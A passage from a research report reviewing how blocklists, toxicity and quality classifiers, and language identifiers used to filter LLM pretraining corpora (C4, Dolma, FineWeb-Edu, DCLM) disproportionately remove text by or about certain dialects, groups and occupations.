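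## Blocklists and toxicity classifiers: whose text is removed

The words that trigger blocklists and toxicity classifiers are more common in writing by and about some groups than others, so these filters also change whose writing ends up in the corpus. Most of the evidence comes from audits that compare removed text with kept text, and very few of these audits examine a trained model.

### Word lists and site lists

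The filter behind C4 is the best documented. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the corpus, describes removing every page that contains any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) traces the list to a search engine, which used it to keep rude words out of its autocomplete suggestions. Blocking a harmless word from autocomplete does almost no damage, but in C4 it removes every page containing that word, however long the page is and whatever the word means in context. The multilingual version of C4 uses the same rule, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024).

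Suppose that each sentence has a probability p of containing a listed word, independently of the others. The rule then drops a page of n sentences with probability

P(dropped) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If listed words occur in 0.2 per cent of a group's sentences, the rule drops 18 per cent of that group's 100-sentence pages. For another group with a rate of 0.5 per cent, it drops 39 per cent. A filter that deleted only the sentences containing listed words would remove 0.2 per cent of the first group's text and 0.5 per cent of the second's. In real text, listed words tend to cluster on the same pages, so the rule drops fewer pages than the formula predicts from the average rate.

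The rule is much more likely to remove long pages. If each sentence has a 0.2 per cent chance of triggering it, a 20-sentence page is dropped 4 per cent of the time and a 1,000-sentence page 86 per cent of the time. C4's totals fit this pattern. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without the word list and got 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, compared with 365 million and 156 billion with it. The list removed 8 per cent of the documents but 21 per cent of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, and those that remained about 430.

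Many listed words have innocent uses. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, found "bitch" many times in a collection of historical newspapers, always referring to a female dog or another animal. *Fietje* (2024), a paper on a Dutch language model, prints a page-level list that includes "zak", an insult that is also the ordinary word for a bag. The paper calls the list strict and describes plans to refine it and add other measures, such as classifiers.

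Word lists also miss harmful text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that a toxicity classifier still flagged 5.75 per cent of C4's documents, while a word-matching check flagged 0.01 per cent. Some of those documents are presumably hateful without using any listed word. But a document counted as toxic if the classifier flagged even one sentence, so if documents had 20 sentences each, false alarms on 0.3 per cent of sentences would be enough to produce the whole 5.75 per cent.

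Other corpus builders block sites instead of words. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes the UT1 blocklist, which schools use to control internet access. Its adult section has about 3.7 million entries. FineWeb's builders also used a site blocklist. Such a list ignores the words on a page, so it keeps a hospital's page on sexual health. But it can remove an entire platform where some users post adult material.

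### Classifiers and their thresholds

A toxicity classifier gives each piece of text a score, and the corpus builder removes whatever scores above a chosen threshold. *Dolma* (2024) describes how this was done for the first version of the Dolma corpus. The developers trained two classifiers on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity, from a dataset released by Google's Jigsaw unit. One scores hateful content and the other sexual or otherwise explicit content. Both were built with fastText, a fast and simple tool that relies mainly on which words and word fragments occur. The developers then split web pages into sentences, scored each one, and deleted only the sentences that scored above the threshold.

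The developers compared two classifier thresholds: 0.4, which removed between 5.5 and 7.3 per cent of the text, and 0.0004, which removed between 29.1 and 34.9 per cent. Small models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally did better on benchmarks, but the developers chose 0.4 because the stricter threshold would have left the corpus smaller than their target. The amount of mildly rude text in the corpus therefore depended on how many tokens they needed. They intended to start with more web text next time and filter it more strictly.

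### The pages missing from C4

Dodge and colleagues also took a random sample of 100,000 documents that the word list had removed and grouped them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, containing 31 per cent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, health, law and politics.

They then measured how strongly words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion were associated with removal. Words for sexual orientations, including "heterosexual", had the strongest association. In a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", the researchers judged 22 per cent of the "lesbian" documents and 36 per cent of the "gay" ones to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of this small sample was text the list was meant to catch, but the list also removed ordinary writing about gay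 people.

Measuring removal by author is harder, because it is rarely clear from a web page who wrote it. Dodge and colleagues used dialect as a substitute. They used a classifier that estimates which of four kinds of English a document most resembles. It was built from 60 million tweets and US census data for the places the tweets came from.

| Most likely dialect | Documents removed by the word list |
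|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

African American English is a rule-governed variety that many, but not all, Black Americans speak. If documents in all four groups were equally long, then by the formula above, blocklisted words would occur about 8.5 times as often per sentence in African American English documents as in White-aligned ones. After filtering, White-aligned English made up 97.8 per cent of C4 and African American English 0.07 per cent.

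These figures depend on the dialect classifier, which is unreliable on web pages. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to check C4 documents that the same classifier had assigned to the dialect. The speakers found features of it in 45 per cent of the documents where the classifier was least confident, but in only 23 per cent of those where it was most confident. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Before the word list was applied, nearly 15 per cent of the documents overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. The 42 per cent is therefore a removal rate for pages whose vocabulary resembles that of certain tweets, not the share of Black Americans' writing that C4 lost.

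The evidence is stronger for the direction of the finding than for its size. Deas and colleagues also tracked grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and filtering with the word list made all of them rarer. The filtering also did some of what the list's users wanted, since the three speakers judged that more of the unfiltered text than of the filtered text reinforced stereotypes or was inappropriate for a model to produce. But they agreed with one another very little on either question.

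### How classifiers learn to penalise a dialect

Classifiers could in principle do better than a word list by using context, but they learn from human labels, which have the same problem. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets. The classifiers tended to label tweets in African American English as abusive substantially more often than tweets in Standard American English.

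*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why toxicity classifiers wrongly flag text by or about minorities. First, annotators are often unfamiliar with African American English and misjudge it as toxic, as Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019. Second, people direct a lot of abuse at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" often appear in comments that annotators correctly label as toxic, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

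Xu and colleagues used such labels in several techniques to make GPT-2 less toxic, then measured how well the model still predicted harmless tweets. One technique, which steers the model away from text that a classifier rates as toxic, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities. Another technique has adjustable strength. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, and this ratio rose to almost 400 at the strongest setting. The experiment shows that biased labels can make a model worse at predicting harmless text, and that the damage grows as the technique gets stronger. It does not show what filtering a corpus would do, because all of these techniques act on a model after pretraining.

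Filters designed for pretraining also tend to disfavor African American English. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters, for language, toxicity and quality, on web documents that the dialect classifier had labeled with high confidence. Thirteen gave African American English lower average scores than White-aligned English, making its removal more likely. Average scores do not show what share of text each filter would remove at its usual threshold. The comparison also relies on the classifier's most confident labels, which native speakers confirmed least often.

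Developers can correct part of the bias. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a hate speech classifier to rely less on signs of dialect. False alarms on African American English fell substantially, with little loss of accuracy on hate speech.

### Different filters remove different text

Dodge and colleagues studied one filter, while Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared several in *What Are They Filtering Out?* They first reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the filtering methods into eight types. They found that developers increasingly disclose little about their filters. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, for example, do not mention a method for removing harmful text from the pretraining data.

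They then ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English documents. They searched every sample for the names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth, and found about 128,000 mentions. They use "post-colonial" to mean people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each of the five toxicity filters removed.

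| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API (Google's classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (a free classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |

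Three of the five filters remove mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men, although Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the filters always do. Perspective barely distinguishes the groups, and the slur list removes more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women. Part of the gap comes from text that the filters are meant to catch, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed was pornographic actor.

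C4's word list would lower women's share of the mentions of Westerners only slightly, from 20.6 per cent to 20.3 per cent. The shortage of women in the corpus comes almost entirely from the web itself. However, this estimate is based on removing single sentences, and C4's actual rule removes whole pages, so its effect is probably larger.

The filters also flag different text as harmful. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but only about 950 were flagged by both, roughly a quarter of all the sentences flagged by either. Some of this difference comes from the thresholds the researchers chose. The word lists also cover different subjects. The most common matches for C4's list were sexual words such as "porn" and "nude", while those for the slur list included "slave", "blacks" and even "married to". Two developers who both report removing toxic text may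 therefore have removed largely different text. Quality filters are no substitute for toxicity filters, because one modelled on Wikipedia kept at least nine in ten of the sentences that the toxicity filters had flagged.

### Transgender people, and what human readers would keep

The most recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026), looks at words for groups instead of named individuals. It ran four pretraining filters on the sentences in 102,727 Common Crawl documents: C4's word list, the Hatebase list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit forums. It also ran three guardrails, which are models that screen users' messages to an assistant and its replies. It compared groups using the 72,659 sentences that at least one pretraining filter flagged.

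| System | Sentences mentioning cisgender people | Sentences mentioning transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Among the pretraining filters, only the word list flagged transgender mentions more often. The slur list flagged them less often, and the two classifiers flagged the groups at nearly the same rate. The word list also flagged 61.4 per cent of sentences that mention women, 47.3 per cent of those that mention men, and 99.3 per cent of those that mention Central Americans.

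All of these percentages are shares of sentences that some filter had already flagged, so they don't measure how much of all the text about a group the word list removes. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 sentences about each of two groups. Filters flag 100 sentences about the first group, 77 of them because of the word list, and 200 about the second, 97 of them because of the word list. The list then accounts for 77 per cent of the flagged sentences about the first group and 48.5 per cent of those about the second. As a share of all sentences, however, it flags 0.77 per cent for the first group and 0.97 per cent for the second, so the second group loses more text to the list. The published figures can't rule out a case like this. They do show that when a filter removes a sentence about transgender people, the cause is usually a listed word.

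The guardrails' higher rates for transgender people are inconclusive. The guardrails may share the word list's bias, or more of the flagged sentences about transgender people may come from pornography.

For comparison, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of what the guardrails flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence explaining how doctors examine warts, which an annotator wanted to keep for people with the condition. The reasons for keeping text most often concerned practical information (76 sentences) and political viewpoints (54).

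The 88.5 per cent probably overstates the filters' error rate, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and those are likely to be the doubtful cases. The two students disagreed with each other on 15 per cent of their decisions, and their Cohen's kappa was only 0.46, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Stranisci and colleagues treat the exercise as preliminary.

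### The case for filtering

A model trained on abuse will learn to produce it, and the Dolma developers say they filter their data to limit this. Arnett and colleagues add an argument about models that anyone can download. A company that runs its own chatbot can screen every reply, but it can't do this when other people run the model on their own computers. Safety measures for these models therefore have to be part of training, and Arnett and colleagues want them to start with the data.

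Filtering need not reduce general ability much either. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes scoring each pretraining document for harmfulness and removing those above a threshold, with no significant drop on tests of general knowledge, code and prose. That project targeted dangerous capabilities, so its result is little evidence about the effects of filtering offensive language.

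Developers also filter text to reduce legal risk. Many countries prohibit possessing child sexual abuse material, some prohibit incitement to hatred, and privacy laws can apply to personal details copied from the web. Toxicity filters address only part of this risk. Stranisci and colleagues ran Llama Guard on 257,210 sentences that no pretraining filter had flagged, and 68.6 per cent of its unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy. Dolma's developers use separate rules to remove email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses.

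Dodge and colleagues accept the aim of removing abusive text but advise against using word lists to do it. Arnett and colleagues propose an alternative to deletion. Their classifier rates text from 0 to 3 on five kinds of harm, including racial bias and violence. Mildly harmful text stays in the corpus with a warning attached, and a model rewrites the worst passages to make them harmless. This keeps text from more authors in the corpus, although the rewritten passages lose their original wording.

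### From missing text to a model's views

None of these audits tested whether the removed text would have changed a model's values. For general questions, the loss of African American English probably matters very little under the writer formula. Deas and colleagues found that the dialect made up 0.11 per cent of C4's documents without word-list filtering and 0.08 per cent with it. Even if all the missing writers disagreed with everyone else, their absence would change the model's answer by less than 0.05 percentage points.

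The effect could be larger on a narrower subject, and it could go in either direction. Suppose that half the text relevant to a question about same-sex marriage comes from writers who approve nine times in ten, and half from writers who are evenly divided. The model's probability of approving is then 70 per cent. If a word list removes 30 per cent of the first group's text and 10 per cent of the second's, approval falls to 67.5 per cent. If the second group uses more slurs and the two removal rates are swapped, approval rises to 72.5 per cent. The audits can't be used to distinguish these cases, because they count mentions of gay and transgender people without recording who wrote the text or what view the writer expressed.

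The filters probably have little direct effect on party politics, because they mostly react to sex and slurs. One sentence in Stranisci and colleagues' annotated sample accuses the Democrats of using asylum to bring in foreigners as voters. All three guardrails flagged it, but none of the pretraining filters did.

The closest evidence from a trained model concerns queer slang. *SLAyiNG* (2025) measured how well a one-billion-parameter model, trained on a later version of Dolma, predicted text containing each slang term, and compared the results with the scores from Dolma's filters. Toxicity scores had no significant correlation with how well the model predicted a term, but quality scores did, with the model doing worse on terms whose examples scored low. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that quality filters do more than toxicity classifiers to keep this vocabulary out of a model.

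## Quality classifiers: what counts as good writing

Quality filters remove much more text than toxicity filters. The toxicity threshold in the first Dolma corpus removed at most 7.3 per cent of the text, while the classifiers behind DCLM and FineWeb-Edu each reject about 90 per cent of what they score.

Developers usually train a quality classifier to distinguish examples of good writing, called the positives, from random web pages. The classifier then gives each new page a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the page came from the positives. It learns whatever words and phrases separate the two sets, whether or not they have anything to do with good writing. Whether a page is kept therefore depends on which positives the developers chose and on the rule they use to turn scores into decisions.

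Most of the evidence on whose writing passes quality classifiers comes from audits. Developers have also run data ablations, but mainly to measure how well models trained on the filtered text do on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Simpler rules usually run before the classifier, and they also favour some kinds of writing. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that drops pages where no more than 12 per cent of lines end with punctuation, which removed about 10 per cent of the tokens. Another rule drops pages where at least 67 per cent of lines have fewer than 30 characters. Both rules catch menus and keyword lists, but poems, song lyrics and chat logs often have short, unpunctuated lines too.

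### GPT-3's classifier and its keep rule

For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and WebText, the collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, as positives. The classifier scored each Common Crawl page on its resemblance to them. An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives the rule for what happened next. For each page, a program drew a random number X from a Pareto distribution with exponent 9, in which small numbers are common and large ones rare. It kept the page if X was greater than 1 minus the page's score, s. In the version of the distribution that OpenAI used, which starts at zero, the probability that X exceeds some value x is (1 + x)⁻⁹. Putting 1 − s in place of x gives

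P(kept) = (2 − s)⁻⁹

A page with a score of 1 always passes. The probability falls steeply as the score drops, and a page with a score of 0 passes about once in 500 times. The Pile used the same rule with its own classifier and a much more lenient exponent of 3.

| Score | Kept with exponent 9 (GPT-3) | Kept with exponent 3 (the Pile) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 15% |

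With GPT-3's exponent, a page that scores 0.9 is about 137 times as likely to pass as one that scores 0.1, compared with only five times as likely with the Pile's. *The Pile* (2021) reports that an exponent of 3 kept 24 per cent of the text and an exponent of 9 would have kept 6 per cent. The builders chose 3 because it kept as much text as they needed. Dolma's developers chose their toxicity threshold for much the same reason.

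*CCNet* (2019) describes another way to measure resemblance to Wikipedia, which doesn't need random web pages for comparison. A small language model trained on Wikipedia computes each page's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text. The method then splits the pages in each language into three equal groups by perplexity, and developers can train on the most predictable group or the two most predictable.

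### Which school newspapers score high

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues asked whose writing GPT-3's classifier would keep. They rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description, using equal amounts of Wikipedia, books and an open copy of WebText as positive examples. They then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, and used each school's location to match its newspaper with census data about the people who live nearby.

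Newspapers from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher on average, as did those from counties that lean Democratic. These characteristics tend to occur together, so the researchers used a regression on 968 schools to separate them. The average score rose by about one percentage point with each of the following:

- a doubling of local home values
- a 17-point increase in the percentage of adults with a degree
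- a 14-point increase in the percentage of the county's population that is urban
- a quadrupling of the number of pupils

Each effect is small, but they add up, and GPT-3's rule for keeping documents magnifies them. For a public school with 2,000 pupils in a fully urban county, where the median home costs $800,000 and 60 per cent of adults have degrees, the regression predicts an average score of about 0.36. For a public school with 250 pupils in a fully rural county, where the median home costs $100,000 and 15 per cent of adults have degrees, it predicts about 0.22. Both predictions assume 16 pupils per teacher. Under GPT-3's rule, an article scoring 0.36 has a 1.2 per cent chance of being kept and one scoring 0.22 has a 0.6 per cent chance, so the urban school's article is twice as likely to enter the corpus. These schools are extremes, and all the factors in the regression together explain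 only 14 per cent of the variation between schools.

Subject matter had larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, and those about sport 25 points higher, than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. An impersonal essay on national politics is therefore much more likely to score well than a student's short account of her own life.

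A defender of the filter could reply that it simply recognises better writing. Gururangan and colleagues tested this against three other standards of quality, and the filter matched none of them well:

- **Factual reliability.** The scores of about 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones did not differ significantly. A fluent false story passes as easily as a true one.
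- **Exam marks.** In 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the correlation between the examiners' marks and the filter's scores was only 0.12. The essay question mattered far more, and a question about advertising produced much higher scores than one about travelling in groups.
- **Literary prizes.** Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, nonfiction and novels did well, but poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

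### Occupations and the choice of positives

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) covered much more of the web than school newspapers. They collected 10.3 million websites that have a page about their creator and extracted people's occupations, interests and locations from those pages. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site: five model-based quality filters, one set of quality rules and four programs that identify English.

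For most of these filters they simulated a strict policy, which keeps only the top-scoring tenth of pages, and a lenient one, which removes only the bottom tenth. If a filter ignored occupation, the strict policy would keep 10 per cent of each occupation's pages and the lenient policy would remove 10 per cent. The table shows some of the largest departures from 10 per cent for four classifiers that differ only in their positive training examples.

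| Positives | Most often in the top tenth | Most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit | Correspondent (38%), game developer (37%) | Home inspector (33%), realtor (24%) |
| Pages linked on Reddit | Game developer (43%), game designer (39%) | Home inspector (31%), residential specialist (27%) |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondent (32%), mayor (30%) | Quilter (25%), home inspector (24%) |
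| Wikipedia | Laureate (35%), soprano (33%) | Wedding planner (21%), home inspector (20%) |

The classifiers give higher scores to pages on subjects that their positive training examples cover. Reddit users often link to pages about software and games, and Wikipedia has many articles on classical musicians. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored somewhat lower on all five model-based quality filters, though the relationship was weak. The Wikipedia classifier put 20 per cent of pages by people who call themselves "momma" in its bottom tenth.

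Some results are evidence against the idea that these filters simply favour the powerful. Individuals' pages scored higher than organisations' pages, even though organisations can afford editors, and a country's GDP had no significant relationship with its pages' scores. A page's topic usually affected its score more than its origin did. The filtering method matters as well as the choice of positive examples, since topic scores from the Wikipedia classifier and the perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia agreed only weakly.

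### DCLM and text that explains

DCLM compared several sets of positive examples by training models on the text each one selected. It chose a mixture of OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-generated instructions and answers for training assistants, and popular answers from Reddit's Explain Like I'm Five forum, where users explain difficult subjects simply. The negative examples were random pages from a cleaned web corpus. DCLM trained a fastText classifier on about 400,000 documents, split equally between the two sets, then scored every page and kept only the top 10 per cent, whereas GPT-3's rule could keep some low-scoring pages.

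*DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced DCLM, reports results for models with 7 billion parameters. Its main score averages 22 tests, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect result. The new positives produced a score of 41.0, compared with 37.5 for a mixture like GPT-3's and 35.7 for Wikipedia alone. Keeping the top 20 per cent of pages instead of the top 10 lowered the score to 38.7.

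What a quality classifier counts as good writing depends partly on the positive examples it is trained on. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that most of the positive examples used to train the DCLM classifier are instructions and answers to questions, not encyclopedia articles or books. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that a classifier it trained on the same examples may have learned to treat news articles as low quality because they lack a question-and-answer format. In the audit by Lucy and colleagues, by contrast, news and media sites were among the most likely to reach the top tenth under classifiers like GPT-3's. One developer's filter may therefore favour a newspaper's election report that another's discards.

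The DCLM positives could also affect values in a way the other designs would not. For a survey question, the writer formula gives most weight to writers whose text looks like answers to questions, and this filter increases their share of the corpus. The filter may also favour chatbot text, since a chatbot wrote many of its positives. DCLM's pool of web pages ends before 2023, and little chatbot text was online by then, but newer corpora that use similar classifiers include later crawls. This report cites no experiment on either effect, so both are inferences from how the filter works.

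### FineWeb-Edu and a language model's grades

For FineWeb-Edu, the developers replaced the set of positives with a written description of what they wanted:

1. They asked the assistant model Llama 3 70B to grade 460,000 random FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The instructions award points cumulatively. A page earns its third point if it suits educational use, introduces ideas relevant to school curricula and is coherent. The instructions ask for material at primary and middle-school level, so that highly technical pages do not take all the top grades.
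2. They trained a much smaller model on 410,000 of these grades, because running the large model on the whole corpus would have cost too much. They tested the small model on the other 50,000.
3. The small model graded all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. The developers rounded its grades to whole numbers and dropped every page below 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

The small model had an F1 score of 82 per cent when deciding which test pages reached a grade of at least 3. F1 combines the share of its selections that were correct with the share of suitable pages it found. Here it measures agreement with Llama, not with teachers.

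Penedo and colleagues compared the topics of 50,000 pages from each corpus. The filter greatly increased the share of pages about education and of pages in a group labelled "History, Culture, Politics". It reduced the shares for business, finance and law, for entertainment, and for travel and property. An educational filter can therefore increase the share of political text even if its instructions don't mention politics, though these figures don't show which political views became more common.

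Developers can control such topic shifts. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web pages by topic and format, and shows that developers can set each category's share separately and then apply a quality filter within it. Dolma 3's developers similarly ranked pages within each of their 24 topics. Filtering within topics stops a filter from replacing entertainment with science, but the classifier still determines whose pages are kept in each topic.

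Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether FineWeb-Edu grades reflect content or style. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average grade rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Average grades from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. Average grades rose in all 26 subject areas they examined.

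Rewriting also got some rejected pages through the filter. In the paper's detailed results, the FineWeb-Edu classifier admitted 6 per cent of the rewritten pages after scoring the originals 2 or lower, though the abstract gives about 7 per cent. This is a large change for a filter that keeps only about 9 per cent of FineWeb's tokens. On the same measure, Nvidia's two classifiers admitted 5 per cent and just over 7 per cent.

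Some of the increase may be deserved, because a better-organised page can be easier to learn from. But when the researchers asked master's students to grade 100 pages by the same written criteria, the students' grades averaged 0.77 points below those of a Llama model. The researchers had picked pages on which rewriting made the most difference, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages. Still, it suggests that the large model's grading causes some of the problem, not just the small model's imitation of it. People who write in an encyclopedic style therefore gain more influence on a model's values than people who make the same point conversationally. An organisation could exploit this by publishing its views in that style to get them into training corpora.

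### Language identification and varieties of English

Builders of English corpora must first decide which pages are in English. They score each page with a language identifier and keep those that reach a minimum score. FineWeb requires 0.65 from a fastText identifier, and C4 requires 0.99 from langdetect. The fastText identifier was trained largely on edited text, including Wikipedia.

Lucy and colleagues found that language identification programs give low scores to many English pages from Asia. One program, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Many of the East Asian sites sell industrial products, and product lists score badly regardless of region, but pages from Asia still scored lowest after the researchers accounted for topic and length. Some pages contained names of people, places or products that the programs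 misclassified as another language. Others mixed languages, for instance by printing a Chinese translation beside the English. The true losses are probably larger, because the researchers studied only pages that had already scored above 0.5 on one identifier.

This loss affects which English speakers' writing shapes a model's answers to questions in English. An English corpus may exclude text by a business owner in Taiwan who publishes in both English and Chinese, but keep text by an American competitor.

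African American English faces both language identifiers and quality filters. Deas and colleagues measured how many documents in 12 open corpora a dialect classifier assigned to it:

| Corpus | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM's baseline corpus | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The corpora differ in more than their quality filters, so the clearest comparison is between FineWeb and its educational subset. The share is about 30 times lower in the subset. Part of this drop may be harmless, because an educational filter should remove lists of search terms, which the classifier often mislabels as dialect.

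Much of the African American English that remains in other corpora is not authentic, and a model trained on it learns what others think the dialect sounds like. Native speakers judged that 51 per cent of the C4 documents in which they found features of the dialect were unlikely to be the work of a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human, and others were marketing posts in which companies imitated the dialect.

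Of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested, 13 scored African American English below White-aligned English. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their positive training examples, so training on formal examples does not always put the dialect at a disadvantage. Length may explain part of the gap, because at least some quality classifiers favor longer documents, and the African American English documents averaged 510 tokens while the others averaged 785. Eleven of the filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than tweets or hip-hop lyrics. Such transcripts are rare online, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

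The effect also appears in trained models. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on FineWeb and on its filtered subset, FineWeb-Edu, and measured their perplexity on tweets. On tweets in African American English, perplexity was 247 for the FineWeb model and 575 for the FineWeb-Edu model. On tweets in White-aligned English, it was 99 and 192. The filter therefore added about 1.2 bits per token for African American English and 1.0 for White-aligned English. Most of the increase comes from having less informal writing of any kind, with a smaller additional loss for African American English.

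Researchers are now applying English standards of quality to other languages. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, translated a sample of pages from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. They trained new classifiers to predict those scores from the original pages. On a test of cultural knowledge, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on text selected with the new FineWeb-Edu-based classifier answered 61.6 per cent of questions correctly. The score was 61.4 per cent with a classifier that had learned from multilingual examples, and 59.3 per cent with one trained only on English pages.

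The researchers conclude that adapting the classifiers adds no cultural bias, provided that the original English classifiers have none. That condition is hard to meet, since audits of other English classifiers have found bias. The test also measures whether a model knows a culture's customs, and a model can know them well but still answer moral questions as a typical American would.

### What the benchmarks reward

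Developers defend quality filters by arguing that they produce better models, and the gains are sometimes large. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised scores from 33 to 37 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many academic subjects, and from 46 to 57 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6 per cent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on the next-best corpus needed 300 billion to do about as well. Without any filtering, developers would use much of their computing power to train models on advertisements and gibberish.

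A benchmark can only justify a filter for the abilities it tests. The benchmarks used to develop FineWeb and DCLM mostly cover exam questions and common sense, such as choosing a plausible ending to a description of everyday events. FineWeb-Edu was filtered for text that suits school curricula, and unsurprisingly, models trained on it do better on school science. Deas and colleagues point out that the benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American English, which means that a developer can remove it from the corpus without lowering the model's scores.

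The tests also use only questions with answer keys. A filter could therefore change how a model answers a question such as whether the state should restrict abortion, without affecting the benchmark average. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated their models only on academic benchmarks, and *DataComp-LM* lists fairness and safety as areas for further work.

Stricter filtering does not always help, even on the benchmarks. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of text selected with different exponents in GPT-3's keep rule. According to Gururangan and colleagues, aggressive filtering made the models worse at their tasks. DCLM's developers found that stricter filtering helped when they trained the classifier on their own positive examples, at least down to keeping the top 10 per cent of text.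 A developer can't infer from one classifier's success that another one selects useful text.

None of these comparisons measured the models' stances. The nearest evidence is again perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, not whether its answers would express the same views. The FineWeb-Edu model was worse than the FineWeb model at predicting posts from Reddit and several misogynist forums, and better at predicting academic papers and Wikipedia's articles on religion. This suggests that the FineWeb-Edu model's default answers may lean further towards the views of people who write reference works, but it doesn't show how far.

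The size of any effect depends on how strongly style and opinion are correlated. In the worked example for the writer formula, the two groups disagreed sharply, so a filter that deleted half of one group's text raised agreement from 58 to 70 per cent. If 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second had agreed with the proposition, the same filter would have raised agreement only from 52 to 55 per cent.

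Researchers could test this without training new models, because Hugging Face has released the models from its FineWeb experiments, including those trained with and without the educational filter. These models are small, so their answers to survey questions would probably be close to random. But researchers could compare how models trained with and without the filter complete the same sentences about politics and religion, or how well they predict matched texts from opposing sides.

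## Political text and political stance

The filter audits counted dialects, occupations and topics, but they did not record which political opinions the pages expressed. Other researchers have labelled those opinions and compared them with models' answers. Most of this evidence is correlational, and only a few experiments have tested whether training a model on partisan text changes its answers.

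### Sampling and labelling a corpus

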